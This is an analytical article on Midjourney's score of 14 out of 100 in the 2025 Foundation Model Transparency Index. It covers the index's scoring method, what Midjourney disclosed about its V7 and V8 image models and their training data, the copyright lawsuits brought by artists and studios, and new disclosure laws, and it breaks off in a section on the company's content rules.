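# Midjourney's Score of 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

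## How the index arrived at 14 out of 100

Midjourney, founded by David Holz, makes an AI image generator of the same name. Users type a description or supply a picture on the company's website or the chat platform Discord, and the model returns new images. Midjourney offers no public API, which would let other companies' software use the model, and does not release the model's weights, the learned parameters others would need to run a copy. The company also has a video model, and it announced its first hardware project in June 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Midjourney, the AI image generator, is developing a full-body ultrasonic scanner*).

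In December 2025, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT gave Midjourney 14 points out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Midjourney tied with xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, for the lowest score among the 13 companies assessed. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can serve many products and uses. The index scores what a company discloses about its flagship model, which for Midjourney was V7, an image model released for public testing in April 2025. It does not grade the model's quality or safety. A company can earn a point by disclosing a bad practice, and on many questions it can earn one by disclosing that it does nothing in the area in question.

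### A hundred questions, mostly new

The index began in October 2023. Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that the team created it because companies in the field were becoming less transparent. For the first edition, the team scored 10 companies from public documents. The mean score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the second, in May 2024, the team asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. The mean rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise to information that companies first made public in those reports, on an average of 16.6 questions per company. The third edition came out in December 2025, and no 2026 edition appears to have followed as of early December 2026.

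Each of the 100 questions, which the team calls indicators, is worth one point, with no half credit. Each comes with notes on what counts as a yes and with a specimen answer. They fall into three domains:

- 34 upstream indicators on what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour;
- 30 model indicators on the model itself, its tests, its risks and its release;
- 36 downstream indicators on its use and effects, including the rules for users.

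All points weigh the same, so a roadmap of future products earns as much as the size of the training data.

The team rewrote most of the list for 2025, keeping nine indicators unchanged, revising 36 and adding 55. Many became stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the last phase of training. A company that claims outsiders can reproduce a test must now provide open-source code and the prompts. The team loosened other requirements, such as by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. The fall in the mean score from 58 to 40.69 therefore reflects stricter indicators and a different set of companies, as well as less disclosure. Midjourney has no earlier score for comparison.

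### Scoring a company that did not take part

In late April 2025 the index team asked each of 23 companies for a transparency report, a document that answers all 100 indicators. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% the year before, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The team wrote the reports itself for six of the others, which it thought too significant to leave out. Midjourney was one of the six, chosen to represent image models. Wan and colleagues do not say whether the company declined or never answered.

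The team worked from what Midjourney itself had published, since press coverage does not count as disclosure. Team members searched for this information, and so did an AI agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 4 model and made up to 10 web searches per indicator, restricted to the company's own sites. The team then compared the results. For Midjourney, the agent found information that people had missed on eight indicators and missed information that people had found on four. Eight is a fair number of oversights for a company that publishes so little, and a reason to treat any single zero with some caution, although none of the eight was upstream. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so people checked every item, and no AI system set a score.

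Two team members then scored each indicator independently, for a total of 1,300 decisions across 13 companies. The pairs agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Yes-or-no scoring produces some agreement by chance, but 89.4% is well above the roughly 52% expected if two people awarded points at random at the index's average rate.

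Next, every company received its scored report and had a week to make a first response. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. A gain of that size would have raised Midjourney's score to about 24, above that of the French company Mistral.

There is no sign that Midjourney used the opportunity. Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek as companies that wrote no report but engaged with their scores. They also thank individual staff at 10 of the 13 companies, but nobody from Midjourney. The company does not appear to have responded publicly to its score since.

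### The result

The scores, with the authorship of each report, were as follows.

| Company | Model | Score | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
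| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index team |

Midjourney scored 0 of 34 points in the upstream domain, where the mean was 9.2 and Mistral was the only other company to score 0. It scored 5 of 30 in the model domain, the lowest result there, against a mean of 13.8. Its other 9 points came from the downstream domain, out of a possible 36. The mean there was 17.8, and at least one company scored lower than Midjourney.

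Midjourney and xAI both scored 14, but they earned some of their points on different indicators. They received the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators, sharing eight points, and each earned six points that the other did not. The only lower score in the index's three editions was Amazon's 12 in 2023. Amazon scored 39 in 2025, on stricter questions.

### What the number measures

Based on the right-hand column of the table, companies that wrote their own reports average 54, while those whose reports the team wrote average 25. The index may therefore be measuring willingness to fill in a form rather than transparency.

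Companies that write their own reports seem to score higher partly because they can disclose things no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart, and partly because they are more open in general. The effect of writing a report is largest upstream, where 59% of the indicators yielded points only to companies that wrote their own, compared with 17% in the model domain and 22% downstream. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on inherently public things, such as open weights or terms of use, which the team would have found anyway. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six, while the others averaged 3.5 and Midjourney scored three.

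Every company earned two of the six points, for a change log and for terms of use, which makes the gap look smaller. On the other four, the companies that took part averaged 2.6 and those that stayed away averaged 1.5. Four indicators are limited evidence, but they suggest that the companies that stayed away really do publish less. Midjourney's total score is 11 points below even that group's average.

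Midjourney also missed points that a company can earn by disclosing what it does not do. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gives the evidence and scoring notes for each indicator. On about 20 of those where Midjourney scored zero, a company could earn the point by stating, for example, that it has no whistleblower policy, pays no rewards to people who report flaws, or has hired nobody to assess the model's risks. If Midjourney lacks everything these indicators cover, saying so would have raised its score to the mid-thirties, about where OpenAI stands. Awarding points for such statements is odd but defensible, because an outsider who finds no policy cannot tell whether the company has none or keeps it private unless the company says so.

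Some points went the other way. Midjourney earned three because a question did not apply to it:

- indicator 62, on the main channels that distribute the model, because it has no public API and does not release weights;
- indicator 63, on the numerical precision at which the model runs in those channels, for the same reason;
- indicator 89, on protections against attack for outside developers, because it has no outside developers.

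Removing these three from both the points and the total leaves Midjourney with 11 of 97, or 11.3%. The drop is small, but the reasoning behind these points is not entirely consistent. For indicator 65, the scorers counted the website and Discord as distribution channels. By that reasoning, Midjourney earns indicator 62 outright and loses 63, since it has never stated the precision. Indicator 39 covers how outside researchers can obtain free API use, and Midjourney received a zero there, with no allowance for the missing API. (Its guidelines do mention "a few rare exceptions", so the indicator may have some relevance.) The paper's own list of models even shows V7 as released by API. None of this moves Midjourney far from the bottom, but it does mean that a difference of one or two points, such as one that might break the tie with xAI, is not meaningful.

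Another difficulty is that Midjourney's V7 was the only one of the 13 models that produces images. Adobe declined to take part, Stability AI did not respond, and the team scored Google and OpenAI on models that output text. Many of the example answers are written for language models, with data counted in tokens and tests of coding ability, and the scorers could not tell whether V7 has the intermediate reasoning text that indicator 87 covers. Still, image models do not always score badly, since Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, finished well above the mean in 2023.

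### The main criticism, and how much of it still applies

The most detailed published attack on the index appeared on the research group EleutherAI's blog eight days after the index launched. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, not how transparent the company is. They disclosed that they had worked on the openly released language model BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it, and they thought the model deserved 85 points.

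The 2025 edition addresses some of their several complaints about method. They objected that GPT-4 had earned half the available points for methods and basic model facts, even though OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance on either. The stricter indicators largely fix this, and OpenAI scored zero on all four questions of basic model information in 2025. They also objected that only 3 of the 100 points were for releasing weights and training data, which researchers consider the core of transparency. By a generous count that includes code and reproducible tests, the figure is now 7. Finally, they showed that the scorers had overlooked facts in BLOOM-Z's own documentation. The AI agent partly remedies this, and the eight items it found for Midjourney show that the problem was real.

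The complaint about questions that do not apply is harder to answer. Critics at EleutherAI counted more than 10 of these for BLOOM-Z. The index team replied that it would give the point to any developer that said it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalise people for failing to disclaim everything in advance. In 2025 the team wrote its rule about such statements into many more indicators, which helps only companies that answer. Midjourney got the benefit of the doubt on only three questions.

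The broadest criticism of the index is that it is really about corporations, and the team has in effect agreed. Wan and colleagues describe it as a measure of companies, exclude non-profit and academic developers, and have added questions about internal organisation. This answers the objection made on behalf of BLOOM-Z, and Midjourney is the kind of developer the index is now meant to assess.

The critics also feared that companies would write for the score by hiring staff to work down the checklist and produce documents of little use to anyone. The 2025 edition has not removed that incentive and may have strengthened it, since companies now receive sample answers to follow. Almost every disclosure in IBM's 95-point report mirrors the format of those samples. Midjourney's 14 doesn't have this problem because the company wrote nothing for the index. Its points rest on what it had already told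 its users, or on its having no API.

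## What Midjourney published about V7 and its risks

Midjourney opened V7 to its users on April 3, 2025, as an alpha, an early version for public testing. The main document released with it was a blog post that takes two minutes to read. In the post, *V7 Alpha*, Midjourney promised better handling of text prompts, richer textures and more coherent bodies, hands and objects. It also introduced Draft Mode, which produces rougher images at ten times the speed and half the cost. On the website, a user in Draft Mode can type or speak an instruction, such as "swap the cat for an owl", and the system rewrites the prompt and starts a new image.

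V7 was the first Midjourney model with personalization on by default. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney V7 Launches With ‘Draft Mode’ That Costs Less* (2025), each user had to rate 200 images before using V7, and Midjourney used the ratings to build a profile of that person's taste. The company estimated that the rating took about five minutes. Because the same prompt can produce different pictures for different people, anyone testing the model would have to state which profile, if any, was on.

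When V7 launched, its standard speed setting was not ready, and upscaling, editing and retexturing used V6 models. Midjourney said it would update these later. More than a year after the launch, the feature chart on Midjourney's help page *Version* still listed V6.1 as the model for V7's upscaling and editing. An image "made with V7" may therefore have been processed by two models, and a full account of V7's risks would have had to cover both.

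Holz gave the only technical detail when he called V7 a "totally different architecture", as Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7* reported. The company has not described that architecture, but the remark suggests that what outsiders had learned about V6 might not hold for V7.

Midjourney made V7 its default model on June 17, 2025. *V7 is now the default model!* cited "months of testing" and listed the improvements over V6.1 but gave no test results. Midjourney also provided help pages on the settings and a running log of updates. It did not publish a technical paper or a system card (a developer's description of a model and its tests, risks and safeguards).

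### Five points, all for the release process

The index divides its 30 model indicators into six groups, and Midjourney scored in only one of them.

| Group | What it covers | Midjourney's points |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | Architecture, size, origins and running speed | 0 of 4 |
| Model access | Research access, weights and links to AI agents | 0 of 4 |
| Capabilities | Abilities the developer trained for, and tests of them | 0 of 4 |
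| Risks | Risks considered, risk tests and outside testers | 0 of 5 |
| Model mitigations | Safeguards trained into the model, and protection against theft | 0 of 5 |
| Release | Stages, risk thresholds, versions, plans, channels and terms | 5 of 8 |

Midjourney received two of the five points, for distribution channels and quantization (numerical precision), because it has no API. It received two more for its change log and terms of use, as did all 13 companies. Midjourney earned the change log point with its update posts and a help page on older versions, which together record the new features in each version.

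Indicator 61 requires a public roadmap for future models or features, with rough timing. The V7 announcement included a short one, which promised new features every week or two for 60 days. The biggest was a tool for reusing characters and objects, Omni Reference, which Midjourney had released by the time V7 became the default. Stanford CRFM based the point on a broader plan from the announcement of Midjourney's first video model. The company's ultimate aim was to simulate open worlds in real time. Over the next year, it planned to build the parts separately, including video, 3D and real-time models, and then slowly combine them. This plan easily meets the standard, but it describes the company's hopes for future products and includes almost nothing about V7.

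Midjourney came close on three other indicators. One concerns the time and computing power needed to produce an output. The company announced that V7 had become about 40% faster, with render times falling from 36 to 22 seconds in Fast mode and from 13 to 9 in Turbo (a cut of only 31%). The indicator requires a clearly specified task on clearly specified hardware, along with the computing power used. Midjourney gave only the render times, which can't be used to compare V7's efficiency with another model's, so its score of zero on this indicator seems right.

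The indicator on versions covers how a company labels, updates and retires its models, and how it tells users. Midjourney explains its version numbers, dates each release and shows users how to switch back to an older model. It did not say how long older models would remain available or how much warning users would get before losing one, which would matter to an illustrator halfway through a project in the style of V6.1.

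The point for release stages was the closest miss, and a more generous scorer might have awarded it. Midjourney's posts mention a "pre-release rating party", then the alpha in April and the switch to default in June. The scorers accepted that some stages could be inferred, but withheld the point because they could not establish that the list was complete. For instance, Midjourney never said when the alpha ended.

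### How V7 works and how well

To earn the point for basic model properties, a company must disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. Midjourney disclosed only the inputs and outputs, and the scorers were still unsure whether V7 itself accepted speech and produced text. The company's description suggests that it does not, since the conversational mode edits the prompt and then starts a new image job, which sounds like a language model placed in front of the image model. Midjourney calls it an "LLM" mode in its help pages, but the evidence in the transparency report does not identify the language model.

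It is also unclear whether Midjourney built V7 from an earlier model. A company can earn that point by stating that its model does not derive from any other. Midjourney came close by calling V7 "an entirely new model", but the phrase appeared in a warning that users might need to write their prompts differently, so it reveals little about how the company trained V7.

OpenAI also scored zero on model information, and many companies treat architecture as a trade secret, so these zeros do not distinguish Midjourney. The zeros on access do little to distinguish it either, and one of them is debatable. Indicator 42 covers the protocols AI agents can use to work with the model, but Midjourney forbids automated use of its service. If the quantization indicator does not apply to a company without an API, the one on agent protocols probably should not either.

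Wan and colleagues found that Midjourney was the only one of the 13 companies to publish no capability evaluation. Its claims for V7 were all promotional, such as "much smarter with text prompts" and "significantly better coherence". These claims may well be true, but Midjourney published no measure of how much better V7 was than V6.1, or on what sort of prompt.

Beauty is harder to score than computer code, but a standard method is to show people two models' images for the same prompt and count how often they prefer each one. Midjourney was unusually well placed to do this because it had users rate images before the release and asked each new user of V7 for another 200 ratings. It did not publish any findings from these ratings about the model's quality.

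The alpha label is a better excuse. V6.1 was still Midjourney's default when the index team began writing its reports in May 2025, and a company might reasonably hold back full documentation until a model is finished. But Midjourney added no evaluation when it made V7 the default in June, and the transparency report includes evidence dated as late as October 28.

Other companies' evaluations have weaknesses too. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data, so all 13, including Midjourney, scored zero on this point. Such overlap can inflate test results.

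### Risks and safeguards

Midjourney mentioned shortcomings once in the V7 announcement, saying that the model had "probably a few weaknesses" and that the company wanted to learn from users what it was good and bad at. In context, this was about picture quality. The index assesses whether a company has published a list of the harms it considered during development and measurements of them before release. Midjourney published neither. Its rules prohibited users from making many kinds of harmful image, but they don't indicate how often the model will make such images anyway.

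Midjourney was one of four companies, out of 13, that did not list the risks they had considered, and one of nine that did not publish risk evaluations at release. The missing list is more telling, because writing one requires no testing and reveals no obvious trade secret.

Four of the five indicators on safeguards concern only post-training mitigations, which are changes a developer makes to the model itself in the last phase of training to reduce harm. They cover what these changes are, which risk each one addresses, how well they work, and whether outsiders can repeat the tests. A filter that blocks a prompt before it reaches the model does not count here, although such measures earn credit in the index's downstream domain. If Midjourney relies on filters alone, saying so would have earned it at least two of the four points. The notes for the other two require a company to report that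 it does not mitigate risk, with no mention of the method. Midjourney said nothing, so a reader cannot tell whether V7 itself has been trained to avoid harmful images or would produce them if a prompt got past the filters.

The fifth safeguard indicator covers theft of the model's weights, and Midjourney disclosed no protections against it. Theft would matter for the same reason, because someone running a stolen copy could leave out the company's filters.

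Risk thresholds are the levels of danger at which a company would delay, change or cancel a release. The example answer is about biological weapons, which have little to do with image generators, but the same idea applies to other risks. A company could decide, for example, not to release a model that produces sexual images of real people in more than a set share of tests. Midjourney has not disclosed any thresholds.

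### What OpenAI and Google published about their image models

V7 was the only image generator in the index, so the fairest comparison is with documents the index did not score. OpenAI released 4o image generation, the image generator built into ChatGPT, on March 25, 2025, nine days before V7, and published an addendum to the GPT-4o system card with it.

OpenAI disclosed that the model is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image in sequence, much as a language model builds a sentence. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 3 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In its risk tests, OpenAI measured how often the system avoided unsafe output and how often it avoided refusing harmless requests. The safeguards it described included refusals by the chat model, blocks on prompts and checks on finished images. People from outside the company helped test the system by trying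 to provoke harmful results. OpenAI also compared the model with DALL·E 3 for demographic bias and acknowledged that problems remained.

In the addendum, OpenAI did not give the model's size or describe its architecture in any detail, so it would have failed the index's question on basic properties, as Midjourney did.

Google's August 2024 technical report on Imagen 3 is stronger on capabilities. Google identified the model as a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and discussed its work on safety and on how the model represents different groups of people. It too left out the model's size. Google had people compare Imagen 3's images with those of several rivals, including Midjourney's V6. Imagen 3 came out ahead overall, but V6 did best on visual appeal, which is better evidence for the appeal of Midjourney's images than Midjourney offered when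 it launched V7.

Both companies' documents show that makers of closed, commercial image models can describe their tests and safeguards without revealing how to build the product, though neither document would score well on every model indicator.

### V8 and later models

Midjourney has since replaced V7. It released an alpha of V8 on March 17, 2026, and V8.1 on April 30. V8.1 became the default on June 11, and V8.2 came out on July 24, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's posts. V8.2 was still the newest main image model in early October, when Midjourney began testing a "Thinking Mode" that checks an image against the prompt and tries again.

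Midjourney's documentation has hardly changed since V7. Like the V7 post, *V8 Alpha* covers features, speeds and prices, and includes a request for feedback. The warning is also nearly the same, with "weaknesses" in place of "probably a few weaknesses". *Version 8.2* is a one-minute read with four bullet points. In the first, Midjourney promises images that are "more creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh". Neither post covers architecture, test results or risks.

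Midjourney has made slight progress on two of the indicators it narrowly missed. When V8.1 became the default, Midjourney gave users two weeks' notice that it would retire the V8.0 alpha. The versioning indicator covers this kind of warning, though a single notice does not establish a policy.

Midjourney has also published more about speed and computing time. A V8.1 image takes 4 seconds at standard resolution and 12 at high resolution, and a high-resolution job is listed at 1.33 minutes of GPU time, nearly seven times the 12 seconds. Each job may run on several GPUs at once, or the minutes may be a billing unit rather than a measure of actual use. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the hardware.

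Release notes between May and October 2026 were mostly about folders, menus and editing tools. The items closest to safety were a corrected error message for images blocked by the output filter and an appeal button for suspended accounts. In August, Midjourney released its first V8.2 editing model, again without a published evaluation. V7 had launched nearly 17 months earlier with V6 models used for editing.

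The newest release in the family is Niji 8, part of a series of anime-style models that Midjourney develops with the company Spellbrush. In niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026), posted on November 24, the developers called it their fastest and most coherent model yet and showed users how to place the same character in different scenes.

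## Training data and computing power

Midjourney scored zero on all 34 upstream indicators, which cover what went into the model. Twenty of them concern how the company acquired and processed its training data and what the data contains. Nine concern computing power and its environmental impact. The other five cover the stages and aims of training, the training code, the cost of the model and the organisation of the staff.

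### What a passing answer looks like

Most of these indicators require a company to disclose a few specific facts. For public datasets, it must name its five largest sources, and the example answer is one sentence naming two. For crawling, the automated copying of web pages, it must name its crawler and explain how websites can opt out, including whether the crawler obeys robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should not visit. The crawling indicator may be the most useful of the 34 for an illustrator who wants to keep a portfolio out of the next model.

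The indicator on training compute requires a company to disclose how many arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the final training run used and how the company measured this. The example answer is 5 × 10²⁵. One significant figure is enough, so a company can disclose the scale of the run without giving an exact number.

Stanford CRFM recorded that Midjourney had disclosed nothing for 33 of the 34 indicators. The exception was the compute provider, the company whose machines trained the model. In 2023, Google Cloud announced that Midjourney had chosen it as its "infrastructure provider of choice", citing its expertise in training large models. The scorers withheld the point because they could not tell whether Google was still the only provider or whether it had supplied the computers for V7.

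Denying the point was strict but reasonable, because the announcement came two years before V7 and AI companies often change or add suppliers. The example answer for this indicator is "Compute is provided by Google Cloud Platform", so if Google did provide the compute for V7, Midjourney could have earned the point by publishing that sentence.

Midjourney could easily have earned three more points, which cover the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of its training run. If a company doesn't know these figures because it rents its computers, the index still awards the points if the company explains what information it lacks and why.

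Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, but few disclosed much more. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most three upstream points each, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM earned all 34. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, and it reported that its model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing.

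### What was known from elsewhere

Midjourney was more open about its data in 2022, when Holz told Forbes that the company's dataset was "a big scrape of the Internet" and that it had not sought the consent of living artists. He was describing the company's early approach more than two years before V7 came out, so his comments do not establish what V7 was trained on.

Court filings give more detail about Midjourney's training data. In 2023, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and other companies over the use of their work in training. A joint letter from lawyers on both sides, *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025), quotes Midjourney's statement that it filtered images from LAION-400M and LAION-5B to prepare a set of "desirable images" for training. The two datasets are public lists of roughly 400 million and 5 billion captioned images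 on the web. The letter also quotes internal documents about filters for version 5, but it does not connect either dataset to V7.

When the artists asked for every dataset Midjourney had used, the company objected that the data totaled petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025).

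None of this would have changed the score, because the letter dates from December 17, 2025, after the team had gathered its evidence, and the index evaluates the flagship model. An answer of "petabytes" would also fail the indicator on data size, which requires separate figures for images, text and other types of data.

Midjourney's policies on user data make the finding of "no information" harder to assess. *Midjourney Privacy Policy*, a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes clauses covering the prompts and pictures that users supply, as well as personal data collected "through the process of training Midjourney machine learning algorithms". ConductAtlas dates this version to May 5, 2026, so the 2025 wording may have differed. The terms of service also give Midjourney a broad licence to reuse users' prompts and images.

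A user could reasonably conclude from these texts that Midjourney may train on prompts and pictures, but neither clause states that it does. A general clause about training does not satisfy the index, which requires a company to name the products that supply its usage data and to show how it tells users about the practice, for example in a pop-up or a privacy policy.

The "rating party" before V7's release is a stronger hint, since Midjourney had little apparent reason to collect ratings at that stage except to improve the model. The scorers knew of the party, yet they reported finding no information on how Midjourney acquired data. "Very little information" would have been more accurate, though Midjourney still would not have earned the point, because it never said which methods it uses.

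### The studios' lawsuits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, two months after the V7 alpha, and Warner Bros. followed in September. A federal court in California has since combined the cases. Unlike most earlier copyright suits against AI developers, these focus on the pictures and videos that users make of the studios' characters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). But the studios also accuse Midjourney of copying their works for training.

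Disney and Universal's *Complaint* alleges that Midjourney had already begun training its video service and was very likely infringing their copyrights in doing so. In passages quoted in updown.ru's *Disney, Universal Sue Midjourney Over Copyright Claims*, the studios allege that the company gathered its data using "bots, scrapers, streamrippers, video downloaders, and web crawlers", then cleaned the files and converted them for training. They also quote Holz as saying that the company takes "all the data it can, all the text it can". These are one side's allegations, and the studios don't separate V7's data from that of other versions.

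Midjourney's main defense is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Midjourney also accuses the studios of hypocrisy. In its response to the suit, quoted in updown.ru's *Midjourney Slams Lawsuit Filed by Disney to Prevent AI Training*, it said that "many dozens" of its subscribers had email addresses linked to Disney and Universal.

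To support this argument, Midjourney asked for the studios' records on their own use of AI. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of them but found that the broader requests sought irrelevant or legally privileged material, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Midjourney asked the court on June 29 to review that ruling. *Midjourney Thinks Hollywood Should Fess Up About Using AI* (Carter, 2026) reported that the company wanted training datasets, business plans and board presentations about generative AI.

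Midjourney argued that if the studios also train AI on other people's copyrighted work, this is "powerful evidence" that the industry considers the practice fair use. Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back* that the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called Midjourney's efforts a "fishing expedition". Midjourney had never published the kind of information about training data that it was requesting from the studios.

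The studios, meanwhile, are getting Midjourney's data. On September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement between the two sides on how Midjourney will hand it over, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). It covers the image and video datasets behind versions 4 to 8, including V7, and behind the video model. Midjourney must:

- identify every place where it stores the data;
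- copy all of it, with captions and other attached information, to Google Cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts;
- provide a list of the contents, and a sworn statement from a named person that it has left nothing out.

The studios' lawyers can question that person under oath, which is a far more demanding test than the index's, which relies on companies' own statements. But the data goes only to one side's lawyers and experts, and the public learns only that the transfer must take place. The use of Google Cloud for the transfer does not show where Midjourney trained V7.

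The artists' case shows how little of such material may reach the public. By January 13, 2026, Midjourney had produced 79,257 pages of documents and had largely finished handing over the relevant training data, some of it on hard drives, according to the *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026). But the public copy of the December letter redacts most details of Midjourney's filters, including what it did with watermarked images. In the same letter, Midjourney's lawyers said that the company "has been transparent about these matters", meaning that it had given the documents to the artists' lawyers.

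Under Indicator 19 of the index, a company earns a point for naming an independent third party with direct access to its training data. Once the transfer is complete, Midjourney could arguably earn that point by naming the plaintiffs' lawyers, although the indicator is presumably meant for researchers and auditors.

The studios' case remains undecided. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that it is liable for contributing to other people's infringement, citing a March Supreme Court decision on the liability of internet providers. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported the studios' reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion was still pending in mid-October, and even if Midjourney wins it, the claim that Midjourney itself copied the studios' works would remain.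 Later in October, Midjourney also backed OpenAI and Microsoft's fair-use defense against authors and news publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026).

### What the law now requires

Two laws now require AI companies to publish information about their training data, and Midjourney has posted a document under each. Both documents are newer than the evidence used in the index, so the score of 0 out of 34 no longer fully reflects what the company discloses.

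California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites since January 1, 2026, as Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025) explained. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including V7. Developers must give a general summary that includes, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

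Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) was last updated on January 20, 2026, when V7 was still the default model, so it is the more likely of the two documents to describe V7's data. It covers the company's publicly available models as a group. Midjourney says it selects data so that a model can learn "visual patterns, artistic styles" and how pictures relate to words, a purpose that would fit almost any image generator.

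The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. V7, released in April 2025, therefore has until 2027, while V8, released in March 2026, had to comply from the start. Regulators could impose penalties starting August 2, 2026.

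Midjourney had not signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, when the index came out. The law requires the summary whether or not a company has signed. Signing also does not seem to be linked to openness about training, since Mistral signed and still scored zero upstream.

Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists its last update as March 17, 2026, the day of V8's alpha release. It covers V8, V8.1 and V8.2, although V8.1 came out in April and V8.2 in July. Midjourney seems either to have edited the document without changing the date or to have listed the two later models before their release.

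The template has only very broad ranges for the amount of data. For text, Midjourney ticked the lowest, under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is surprisingly little for a model that learns from captioned pictures, since the captions in LAION-5B alone would come to many billions of tokens. Midjourney may have counted captions with the images, or V8 may have trained on a much smaller collection. Either way, a range this wide would not earn the index's point for data size.

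The summary may also be weak evidence of how much computing power Midjourney used to train V8. European Commission guidance generally treats an image generator as a general-purpose model only if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs. Posting a summary implies that V8 passes that threshold, though a cautious company might post one anyway.

Wan and colleagues designed their 2025 indicators to match the categories in the EU template, and they expect the law to raise scores in future editions.

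### Why Midjourney published so little

Midjourney has not explained its silence. Lawsuits are the most obvious reason, and the artists' case shows why a lawyer might advise saying nothing. The artists argue that if Midjourney's filters picked out high-quality copyrighted images, this would count against fair use. They asked for each filter's name, purpose and criteria, and three of the index's indicators cover much the same information about data processing. Holz spoke freely about scraping in 2022, before the artists sued, which is consistent with this explanation.

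Copyright lawsuits can explain missing disclosures on at most the 20 data indicators. They give Midjourney little reason to hide its water use or how its staff is organised. Anthropic settled a major copyright suit for $1.5 billion and still earned three points for disclosures about how it acquires data.

Trade secrets are a better explanation for the zeros on computing power. Google told the index team that figures for training compute, combined with other facts, could help competitors work out its methods. The same concern could apply to Midjourney, whose business depends on pictures that rivals would like to match. But that concern doesn't explain why the company has not named a crawler, since crawlers normally send their names to the websites they visit.

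Midjourney's customers may also have little use for the information. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many upstream points as the others. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its legal risk and has reason to ask what went into it, while someone making a birthday card probably doesn't. Meta, the only other company the index classes as consumer-focused, disclosed the size of its training data and the carbon emissions from training. Two companies are too few to show how much the type of customer matters.

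Wan and colleagues consider company choice the main explanation, because these pressures affect the whole industry but upstream scores range from 0 to 34. Mistral's upstream score fell by 15 points in one year, which is hard to attribute to outside pressure alone, although the indicators also changed. The argument shows that Midjourney could have disclosed more, but not which of the other reasons led the company to say nothing.

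Midjourney's conduct in 2026 supports the authors' view. It posted summaries of its training data once the law required them, while the artists and studios were still suing it over that data.

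## Content rules and their enforcement

Midjourney has published much more about what its users may do than about how it built V7. Its rules are in two documents that form part of its contract with each user. The *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since May 27, 2026, contains a short list of rules, and the *Community Guidelines* gives the details.

### What users may not make

Midjourney states in its terms that it "tries to make its Services PG-13 and family friendly". PG-13 is the US film rating that warns parents about material unsuitable for children under 13. The guidelines instead require content to be "Safe For Work", and in places they are stricter than PG-13. PG-13 films can include gunfights and brief nudity, but Midjourney counts blood and pictures of a shooting as gore, and people in showers as adult content. Taken literally, the adult content rule would exclude Botticelli's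 *Birth of Venus*. Midjourney also bans any image that sexualizes children, whether real or generated.

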